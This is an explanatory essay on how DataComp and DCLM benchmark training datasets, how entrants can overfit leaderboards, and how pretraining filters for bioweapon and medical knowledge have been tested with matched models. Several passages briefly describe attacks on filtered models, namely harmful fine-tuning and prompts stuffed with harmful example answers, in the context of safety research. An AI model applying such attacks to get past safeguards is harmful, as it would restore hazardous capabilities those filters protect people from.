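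The organisers may also have given their own dataset an advantage by tuning the 7B settings on an earlier version of DCLM-Baseline. The advantage is probably small, since CORE stayed between 43.8 and 44.8 as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01. Their 7B comparison of good examples for the classifier is more of a concern, because they ran it before this tuning at a learning rate of 0.0003, less than a sixth of the final 0.002.

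Li and colleagues also tried two other architectures at the 1B-1x scale: a Transformer with small changes borrowed from Gemma, and Mamba, which works quite differently from a Transformer. Scores with both correlated highly with scores from the standard model.

### What DataComp's organisers checked

Gadre and colleagues took most of their hyperparameters from the original CLIP model. To see whether the choice mattered, they reran seven filters at the medium scale with twice the batch size. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.96 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.98 for the 38-test average, and no filter moved by more than one place.

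Doubling the batch size changed how the two best filters compared. With the usual batch size, the combined filter led CLIP-score filtering by 2.4 points on ImageNet and tied with it on the 38-test average. With the doubled batch size, its ImageNet lead shrank to 0.5 points and it trailed by 0.013 on the average, which is about twice the largest difference that a new seed usually makes.

DataComp next replaced the Vision Transformer with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that needs the same amount of compute. The ranking on ImageNet did not change. On the 38-test average, the rank correlation was 0.87, and the LAION-2B rule rose from fifth place to third. With smaller Vision Transformers, DataComp-1B also beat LAION-2B on ImageNet, by 69.2% to 66.6% for ViT-B/32 and 73.5% to 70.2% for ViT-B/16, although the LAION-2B models trained on more than twice as many samples.

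Training for ten times as many steps at the small scale made a much larger difference. The unfiltered pool's average rose from 0.133 to 0.196, overtaking that of the top 30% by CLIP score, which rose only from 0.173 to 0.188. By then, the model had trained on each filtered pair about 33 times, so repetition is the likely cause. The paper describes the effect of training steps and batch size on the rankings as minimal in its main text, but acknowledges in an appendix that the order of some methods "changes quite drastically".

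None of these experiments varied the learning rate, the setting that Wang and colleagues found to matter most. Batch size mattered much less in their tests, where rank correlations at a small learning rate stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and for weight decay from 0.001 to 1. DataComp's checks therefore don't settle the main objection, while DCLM's settle it for large gaps. The objection also applies to DataDecide, which used fixed hyperparameters for every corpus.

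### Other frozen choices

DCLM fixes the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Nearly all its experiments use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, and Li and colleagues note that others may work better for mathematics or for languages other than English. A dataset rich in either could therefore score lower than it would with a better-suited tokenizer.

The models also process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they cannot learn connections across longer stretches of a document. The supplied script shuffles all the text, so entrants cannot choose its order during training. Yet the organisers changed the mixture near the end of training for their own final 7B model, which leaderboard entrants cannot do.

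Neither benchmark fine-tunes its models before testing them, although developers almost always fine-tune a language model before release. Gadre and colleagues tested whether this matters by training only the last layer of their models on ImageNet. The rank correlation between accuracy after this training and zero-shot accuracy was 0.99 for the filtering track and 1.0 for Bring Your Own Data, but this covers one test and a very light form of fine-tuning.

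For DCLM, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their finished 7B model to follow instructions. It scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to users' requests, compared with 10.4 for Gemma's instruction-tuned model and 22.9 for Llama 3's. This shows that a model trained largely on DCLM-Baseline responds well to fine-tuning, but not that competing datasets would rank in the same order after fine-tuning.

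### What tuning would cost

Wang and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings. At DCLM's largest scale, trying all of them would take about 526,000 H100 hours for a single dataset, almost half of what the organisers used for all 416 baseline experiments. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) offers a method that needs less compute, predicting the best learning rate from runs on less data. Finding this rate takes less than 20% of the compute of a full-scale search, and training with it takes only 2% more compute than training with the true best rate. An entrant would still have to run this smaller search for every new dataset.

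Free tuning could also let a laboratory that tried a hundred settings beat one that tried five, even if both used the same data. The frozen recipe was meant to prevent this. It requires only one run per entry, which anyone with the dataset and the supplied code can repeat.

Organisers who allowed tuning would also have to decide what to tune for. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a language model, the predicted best learning rate changed substantially with the text used to measure the loss. The choice would need particular care for hazard filters, because an entrant free to pick the hyperparameters could look for settings that leave the model worse at the target knowledge, and the drop would look like an effect of the filter.

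A small, fixed search over learning rates would avoid most of these problems. The organisers could train on every dataset at the same three rates and keep each dataset's best run, judged by general score. This would take little compute at DCLM's smallest scale. At larger scales, they could reserve it for the few leading entries whose scores are close. If one dataset scores clearly higher than the others at all three rates, its lead probably doesn't depend on the recipe happening to suit it.

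## How the leaderboards work and how entrants can overfit to them

A frozen recipe can favour a dataset by accident, but entrants can also seek an advantage deliberately. DataComp and DCLM rank entries on public leaderboards. Entrants know the tests in advance, and they train and test their own models. A dataset may therefore score highly because it suits those tests, without making models better in general.

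### How an entry reaches the leaderboard

To enter DataComp, a participant runs the supplied evaluation script with an extra flag. According to the DataComp repository, the script uploads the entry's files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The leaderboard shows the name of the method and its authors, with a link to a paper if they supply one. The organisers strongly encourage entrants to publish the list of chosen pairs, the code used to choose them and the trained model, but require none of these. An entry can therefore rank first even if its dataset is private.

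In DCLM, entrants submit the results file from the tests to the DataComp-LM repository by opening a pull request, a proposal to change a project's public code. DCLM is stricter about openness and requires entrants to release either the dataset or the code that builds it. Li and colleagues also require a contamination report on how far the training data overlaps with the tests, and they plan to check the highest-scoring entries themselves.

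The rules on outside data are loose. In the mixing track, DCLM's FAQ forbids only test documents and any data that the entrant cannot release publicly. Entrants to DataComp's Bring Your Own Data track must keep out test images and fill in a checklist of their sources and safety steps. Both sets of organisers reserve the right to reject data that falls short of their safety standards.

Repeating a run will not reproduce a DataComp score exactly. Even with the same random seed, a network failure while the data is streaming can change which image-text pairs are batched together.

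### DataComp entries since 2023

DataComp launched in April 2023, and Ilharco announced a workshop at that year's ICCV, a computer vision conference, to showcase entries. Most of the methods that followed try to improve on the CLIP score:

- T-MARS ignores text in the picture, because a photo of the caption's own words gets a high CLIP score but teaches the model little about images.
- Data Filtering Networks (DFN) trains a CLIP model specifically to filter, using a large private collection of high-quality pairs. Its developers found that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters. A model with high ImageNet accuracy can choose worse data than a weaker one that learned from a small, clean set.
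- HYPE also scores how specific the image and the caption are, so a vague caption counts against a pair even if it fits the picture.
- NegCLIPLoss adjusts the CLIP score for how well the image and the caption match the other pairs in the same batch.

Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, compared several of these with their own filter at the medium scale. Their filter blends 12 scores, nine of them from earlier methods, and a second step then repeats the best pairs more often than the rest:

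| Filter | Year | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp's combined baseline | 2023 | 30.5% | 0.250 | 0.328 |
| HYPE, top 20% | 2024 | 33.8% | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| NegCLIPLoss | 2024 | 33.3% | 0.251 | 0.352 |
| DFN | 2024 | 36.7% | 0.280 | 0.364 |
| HYPE, DFN and NegCLIPLoss together | 2024 | 38.1% | 0.284 | 0.378 |
| Shechter and Carmon, blend only | 2025 | 35.9% | 0.310 | 0.371 |
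| Blend, with more repetition | 2025 | 40.1% | 0.292 | 0.375 |
| Blend, with less repetition | 2025 | 39.5% | 0.310 | 0.378 |

The 38-test average rose by five points between 2023 and 2024 and then stopped rising, while ImageNet accuracy rose by another two points. Shechter and Carmon's March 2025 comparisons with the leaderboard imply that the best medium-scale entries then scored 38.2% on ImageNet and about 38.8% on the 38-test average.

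Small differences in this table mean little. Shechter and Carmon could download only 119 million of the pool's 128 million pairs, so they retrained on what remained of the DFN and NegCLIPLoss datasets, which lowered scores by 0.1 to 1 point. Wizwand's *Multi-modal Representation Learning on DataComp medium Evaluation Suite*, a collection of published results from May 2024, gives DFN an average of 35.4%, one point lower than in the table. It lists T-MARS at 34.1% and HYPE at 31.9%, against 34.3% in the table. The HYPE dataset on Wizwand has only 10 million pairs, which probably explains most of that gap.

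Much of the later work uses the smaller scales. Shechter and Carmon lacked the compute for anything above medium. At the small scale, they reached 8.0% on ImageNet and an average of 18.5%, compared with 6.4% and 18.2% for the best earlier entries on each measure. The ImageNet lead is well beyond the usual variation between seeds, but the lead on the average is within it. DFN is an exception, because its developers also trained a much larger model, ViT-H, which scored 84.4% on ImageNet.

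### Borrowing the setup without entering

Much of the later research uses DataComp or DCLM as an experimental setup and reports its own comparisons. For example, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* uses DataComp's code with the default settings, trains three models per dataset, and reports the mean and standard deviation of each score.

Li and colleagues name WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 as work that builds on DCLM. WebOrganizer (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format, then looks for the best mix of topics and formats. REWIRE (2025) has a language model rewrite pages that a quality filter would discard. At DCLM's 1B, 3B and 7B scales, adding the rewritten pages raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points compared with filtered web text alone.

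SIEVE, a filtering method from October 2024, was tested at DCLM's smallest scale. According to Wizwand's *Language Model Pre-training on Datacomp-LM 400M-1x scale 1.0*, it scored 17.9 on CORE, against 17.61 for a new run of DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues treat a gap more than three times that size as normal variation at the next scale up, so this result is not evidence that SIEVE is better. On MMLU, SIEVE scored 26.0% and DCLM-Baseline 23.9%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

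Researchers who run their own comparison can retrain the rival methods on the images that still exist and use several seeds. But they also choose which rivals to include, and a poorly tuned copy of a rival makes the new method look better than it is. A shared leaderboard was supposed to remove the temptation to pick weak rivals or tune them poorly.

### Selecting data that resembles the tests

DataComp's combined baseline already targets the tests in a mild, permitted way, by keeping pictures that resemble ImageNet's training images. Shechter and Carmon go further and train a scoring model, FLYT, to find pairs that improve performance on ImageNet:

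1. The scoring model gives each pair in a batch a weight.
2. A CLIP model takes one training step on the batch, with the heavily weighted pairs counting for more.
3. The updated CLIP model tries to classify ImageNet training images.
4. The scoring model adjusts its weights to reduce the errors in step 3.

The mathematics is easiest to follow if the training loss is a weighted sum of one loss ℓᵢ per pair. (The real CLIP loss is more complicated because it compares pairs with each other.) The training step moves the model from θ to

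θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

and the effect of a weight wᵢ on the target loss T, measured on ImageNet, is

∂T(θ′)/∂wᵢ = −η ∇T(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

A pair gets more weight if the step that reduces its own loss also reduces the loss on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found that the same alignment determines rankings at very small learning rates, with loss on held-out text in place of the ImageNet loss.

FLYT alone scored 31.6% on ImageNet and averaged 32.3%, about the same as DataComp's baseline. Adding the training sets of 22 DataComp tasks as targets made no significant difference. FLYT was more useful in the blend, where it received the second-largest of the 12 weights.

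The second step, soft cap sampling, had a larger effect on ImageNet. It draws pairs at random according to their scores and lowers a pair's score after each draw. With a small penalty, some pairs appear up to 56 times in training. Compared with the blend alone, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.2 points and accuracy on six related tests by an average of 1.7, but lowered retrieval by 1.8. The resulting entry had the highest ImageNet score, but its 38-test average rose by only 0.4 points, and the gains on ImageNet and the six related tests could account for nearly all of that.

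A larger penalty raised the number of distinct pairs from 25.7 million to 29.4 million. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points and the average score rose by 0.3. These changes are small enough to be noise, but Shechter and Carmon found the same trade-off with simple thresholds. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave better ImageNet accuracy, while keeping the top 20% gave a better average score.

### Whether targeting is legitimate

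Researchers disagree about how far entrants should be allowed to tailor their data to the tests. One argument in favour is that every quality filter has a target, even if its designer never names it. DCLM's own classifier favours text that resembles answers to questions, and most of DCLM's tests involve answering questions. Developers know roughly what they want a model to do, and choosing data for that purpose is part of their job.

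There is also evidence that targeting some benchmarks can improve results on others. Shechter and Carmon fitted the weights of their blend only to ImageNet, and it beat a plain sum of the same standardised scores by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 1.0 on the 38-test average. For language models, BETR, the similarity ranking in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, needed about half as much compute as DCLM-Baseline to reach the same performance. It still matched or beat the other methods when it was aimed at a varied set of benchmarks that excluded the ones used for scoring.

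One objection to these leaderboards is that a benchmark stops being an independent measure once people choose data to do well on it. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, criticises judging data by a single benchmark average. It holds the architecture, recipe and training compute fixed, as DataComp does, but also examines robustness, performance beyond the usual benchmarks and the compute needed to run the model.

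BETR's results on benchmarks it had not targeted are the best reply to this objection, because they test whether the gains extend beyond the targeted benchmarks. Even excellent results on the targeted tests can't show that. A sensible rule would let entrants target any test, provided they disclose it and the organisers also rank entries on tests nobody targeted. Both benchmarks' rules prohibit using the test questions themselves. In practice, though, the difference between targeting a test and using its questions is small, since ImageNet's training and test images come from the same sources and show the same thousand classes.

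### Bringing in outside data through a model

In the filtering track, every training pair or document must come from the pool, but the model that selects them can be trained on any data. DFN was trained on private data and scored 36.7% on ImageNet and 36.4% on the average. Shechter and Carmon's best reproduction from public data scored 34.2% and 34.8%. The private data probably accounts for much of this gap, though the reproduction may also differ in other ways.

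Shechter and Carmon mark the entries that use only public resources, including their own. They count a model as public if anyone can download it, even if its training data is private. Their filter starts from one such model, OpenAI's CLIP.

This doesn't matter much to a developer who wants a good dataset, because the selected pairs are just as useful whoever trained the filter. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know why a filter works or to adapt it to another subject.

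A filter only keeps or discards pages, but a language model that rewrites them can add facts, explanations and question formats from its own training. If REWIRE's rewritten pages improve a model, some of the improvement may come from the rewriter's knowledge rather than from the original web pages. The rewritten pages may still be an excellent training set, but their score does not measure how well someone filtered the pool.

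### Test questions in the training data

DataComp's organisers removed copies of test images with a detector that was far better at finding them than CLIP. When Gadre and colleagues set both tools so that 90% of flagged images were true copies, the detector found 80% of the copies and CLIP found only 2%.

Since CommonPool consists of links, someone could also replace an image after the dataset's release. Gadre and colleagues published a fingerprint of every image so that entrants can check whether a download matches the original.

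DCLM leaves test questions in its pool and relies on contamination reports. To find out whether leaked questions had raised their own scores, Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for passages that contained a test question together with one of its answer options. They removed the matches for MMLU and HellaSwag and trained a new model:

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 51.8% | 77.9% |
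| DCLM-Baseline, matches removed | 52.7% | 78.4% |

If the model had relied on copied questions, its scores should have fallen. Both scores rose slightly, presumably by chance, so copied questions do not explain DCLM-Baseline's high MMLU score. However, the experiment covers only two of the 53 tests, and a search for matching text misses reworded questions. Missing these questions matters most for rewritten datasets, because a rewriting model that has seen a test question may reproduce it in different words.

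### Submitting the best of many runs

An entrant can also gain by luck. Suppose someone trains on n datasets that are all equally good, and scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected score of the best run exceeds the true average by

- 0.85σ for 3 runs
- 1.87σ for 20 runs
- 2.51σ for 100 runs.

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, roughly the figure for ImageNet in DataComp, an entrant who submits the best of 20 runs can expect to gain less than 0.4 points. On a single language test with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gain is 3.7 points. Neither leaderboard shows how many runs an entrant tried before choosing one to submit.

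An entrant who tries twenty thresholds and submits the one with the highest score gets the same boost without cheating. Shechter and Carmon chose their repetition penalty by comparing results on DataComp's tests at the medium scale. As a safeguard, they did not use the small scale until the end of the project, and their filter led there too. They also tried several penalties at that scale, but their ImageNet lead of 1.6 points is too large to be luck.

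Retraining the leading entries with new seeds would remove most of this advantage, because an entry that had a lucky seed is unlikely to get an equally lucky one again. Few organisers could afford to do this at the largest scales.

### Hidden tests and hidden models

Gadre and colleagues prepared three secret test sets for DataComp and planned to release them after a year. An entry that ranks much lower on the secret tests than on the 38 public ones has probably overfitted. A ranking based on only three tests is noisy, so it is better for catching a badly overfitted entry than for comparing two good ones. The secret tests also stop protecting against overfitting once they are public.

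DCVLR, a 2025 competition with some of the same organisers, took stronger precautions. Entrants assembled up to 10,000 examples to fine-tune a model that reasons about images. They could use any data, but each team could submit at most three datasets, along with its code and a written description of its method. The organisers checked the datasets for test questions and toxic content, then did all the training and testing themselves. They also kept the model's identity secret, telling entrants only that it had about 8 billion parameters.

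These rules make several of the tricks harder. The three-submission cap reduces how much a team can gain from luck on the official tests, and teams cannot tune a dataset to the quirks of an unknown model. The winning team, from the University of Hawaii, scored 46.1%, against 38.8% for the organisers' baseline. Of the eight teams in the final ranking, four scored below the baseline, and the fourth-placed team beat it by only 0.01 points.

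The DCVLR organisers could do all the training themselves because fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes little compute. Eight teams with three datasets each need at most 24 training runs. At DCLM's largest scale, 24 runs would take 175,200 H100 hours. An organiser of a pretraining benchmark could still do all the training at the smallest scale, then train on only a few finalists' datasets again at a larger one.

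### What the leaderboards changed

The shared pools, training code and baseline datasets, which many researchers use without entering the contest, have had more visible influence than the rankings.

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) also extends the design to models that take images and text and answer in text. It collects 160 datasets with 6 trillion tokens of captioned images, mixed documents, plain text and instructions. Entrants can filter, mix, reformat or resample this data, then train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. Up to 52 tests across nine subject areas measure the models' performance.

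In these experiments, the mixture of data types mattered more than filtering. Models trained on mixtures with a large share of instruction data improved faster with scale than models trained mostly on captions. An 8B model trained on the best mixture scored 63.6% on a core set of 33 tests, 5.4 points more than with FineVision, the strongest earlier open dataset. A benchmark limited to filtering would have missed most of that gain.

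## Hazard filters already tested by training matched models

Several groups have tested hazard filters with experiments like those in DataComp and DCLM. They train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, with the same architecture and training budget, and compare what the two have learned. Each group has used its own candidate pool, recipe and tests.

### A filter for knowledge about biological weapons

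In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters in two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated version of DCLM's text. The second, called annealing, used another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Half of the annealing data was more DCLM text, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked instructions. The large share of science helped the unfiltered model learn enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference. Each full run took about 15,600 H100 hours, roughly twice as many as a run at DCLM's largest scale.

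Their filter has up to two steps:

1. A keyword list flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" or "reverse genetics"-style laboratory vocabulary. A large language model extracted the terms from 15,231 papers on risky biology, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped those that are also common in ordinary biology papers.
2. A classifier rereads the flagged documents and lets the harmless ones back in. It is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model that reads text in both directions, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents.

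On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The strong filter, which uses only the keyword list, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier for annealing, which lowers the share of documents removed there to 4.96%. Long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the share of tokens removed was probably higher than the share of documents. Keeping training at 550 billion tokens took slightly more than one pass over the filtered data. Judging by DataComp's random subsets, this small amount of repetition should do no harm.

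The main test of the target knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but is not itself dangerous. These are the results, in per cent:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
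| WMDP-Bio, the other 868 questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Both filters clearly reduced the target knowledge with little or no loss of general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but MMLU includes some biology. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage. That gain is more likely to be chance than a benefit of removing virology.

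A filter might also lower scores by removing exam-style text, so that the model is less used to multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 such questions from other subjects. Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of later fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

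### What a WMDP-Bio score measures

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. The 405 questions that all three got right are the guessable questions in the table, and the remaining 868 form a more robust subset. A third version, with 1,076 questions, never shows the options together and instead compares the probability the model gives each answer, adjusted for length.

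The choice of questions changes how strong a filter looks. One way to express its effect is the share of the above-chance score that it removes:

share removed = 1 − (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

By this measure, the strong filter removed 46% of the score on all questions, and the weak filter removed 42%. On the robust subset, the weak filter removed more, 50% compared with 42%. When the options were scored separately, the strong filter removed all of the score and the weak filter removed 84%.

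These differences are probably too small to be meaningful. With 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, before counting variation between training runs. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of the one-step and two-step filters in the two stages of training, and the resulting models all scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust subset. The test can't rank filters this similar, though it easily separates filtered models from unfiltered ones.

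The strong filter lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 points, compared with about 8 on the others. This is odd, because the filter should not affect guesses that need no knowledge. Familiarity with the subject probably helps a model pick the option that sounds plausible, so discarding the guessable questions may also discard some real evidence. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberately false biology to the annealing data, expecting WMDP-Bio scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents still made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it exploit patterns in the test.

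Another problem is that the filter and the test share a source. O'Brien and colleagues built both the keyword list and the classifier from a collection of papers released with WMDP, including some that the question writers had used. The filter is therefore tailored to the test, much as DataComp's best baseline is to ImageNet. A low WMDP-Bio score is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge in those papers, but weaker evidence that it lacks dangerous knowledge of biology that they do not cover.

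### Choosing a filter without training a model

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), they found that the classifier that labels documents most accurately can be the wrong one to choose. Choosing by accuracy avoids the expense of training a model for every candidate filter.

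They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model's answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones. They then used F1 scores to compare ways of detecting the harmful text. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and ask it to judge each document, which scored 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

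Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier for the full scan. They also tested whether adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, or a list of dangerous names, improved it. For each filter, they pretrained one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool, which avoids the repetition in *Deep Ignorance*.

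The small classifier worked best on its own. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, it cut WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the above-chance score, with no significant loss on science, code, mathematics or prose. The list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed the benefit, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that their machine-written test documents did not resemble real pretraining text.

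The fall of 2.9 points is well outside the reported error of 0.4 points on each score. But the unfiltered model showed little knowledge to begin with, scoring well below the 46% that anyone can get on WMDP's biology questions by picking the longest answer. Chen and colleagues don't disclose the model's size or how much text they removed, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that more accurate classifiers were also better filters. They filtered a corpus with several classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, and trained models on the filtered versions. Their accuracy test used real web pages from the same source as the training data, which may explain why it predicted filter quality better than Anthropic's test did.

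### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous domain, because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep everything else, including closely related knowledge of biology. They trained GPT-2-style models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

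A medical filter that removes whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical text in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, while 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

Rathi and Radford tried two alternatives that act on single tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. To label the tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, then trained a classifier that needs little compute on those labels.

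One study compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models and varying the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

Their headline measure is the amount of compute that a filter wastes. Suppose a developer trains a model on filtered data with compute C_f. The model's loss on medical text is the same as that of some smaller model trained on unfiltered data with compute C_b. Then

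slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. This means the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The second figure is less certain than the first. Compute in these runs grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about a 900th of the compute of the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside the range covered by the unfiltered models, and presumably depends on extending the fitted line below the smallest one. Each filter also ran at the threshold that gave its classifier the best F1, so the two figures do not compare filters that reduce biology performance equally. The 521-million-parameter experiment does make that comparison, and it supports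 the same conclusion but does not give as dramatic a number.

Other tests also suggest that the medical knowledge was largely gone. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on other subjects did not drop noticeably, except for a slight fall in biology under token filtering. In open-ended answers, one model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

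Some real hazards may be harder to separate from ordinary science than medicine is from biology. In a post on GRAM, an alternative to data filtering, Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

An entrant to DCLM could not use loss masking, because it changes how the training code calculates the loss. Token removal would also require changing the code so that it ignores the placeholders.

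### Why larger models show a larger effect

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. As models grew, unfiltered ones improved at medicine faster than filtered ones, so the gap widened. The smallest models gave no useful signal on medical exams because they had learned too little even without filtering.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each for 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens. Of their four nested filters, the narrowest removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the broadest removed those from all viruses and their close relatives. Biological databases already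 record which organism a protein comes from, so the filters did not need an error-prone text classifier.

One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest model size, the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while that of the model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both rose by about 0.23. The harm to viral predictions was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes, so a benchmark that used only the smaller models would have missed it. Maiwald and colleagues add that Roland and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of filtering grow with size in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

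The effect varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family, even though the filter had removed all influenza proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

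It is uncertain how far the trend with size continues, because the largest language models in these experiments have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that get past a filter, which would make filtering less effective.

Filtering became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered. A benchmark therefore could not start every entry from the same half-trained, unfiltered model to save compute, because that would weaken the filters it was testing.

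### Experiments that change more than the filter

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, addressed a broader range of harmful text, including harassment, fraud, hacking and sexual content. They trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, scored each document with it and a larger language model, and kept the more severe score. Besides filtering, they had a model rewrite harmful pages as educational text, added conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that the finished model could steer away from them.

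With the whole package, including the filter, the share of attacks that drew a harmful response from the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This result does not show how much of the drop came from the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues retested two of the released models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered, after both had learned to follow instructions. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which need no special facts. The evidence comes from small models, but it is a good reason to test hazard filters on knowledge and not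 to assume they also make a model behave well.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) treats filtering as the baseline to beat and also uses medicine as the stand-in domain. It adds steps during pretraining on a filtered corpus that deliberately make the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The comparison with filtering is informative, but a fixed-recipe benchmark would have to exclude the method because the added steps change the training procedure.

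Developers of large models often report filtering without any matched comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data of a 501-billion-parameter model, and leaves filters for specific hazards to future work. Its account of the filtering gives no results from a model trained on unfiltered data. The report compares Beam with other companies' models on tests of biological knowledge, but those models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the filtering's effect.

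### Why the results cannot rank the filters

| Study | Held fixed | Removed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B model; 550 billion tokens, mostly DCLM text | Documents with terms linked to biological threats: 8.4% in pretraining, 5.0% or 9.4% in annealing | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio and general tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Model of undisclosed size; number of training examples | Documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; share undisclosed | Accuracy on WMDP; science, mathematics, code and prose |
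| Rathi and Radford | Models of 61M to 1.8B trained on FineWeb-Edu | Medical documents or medical tokens | Loss on medical and biological text, compute slowdown, exam questions |
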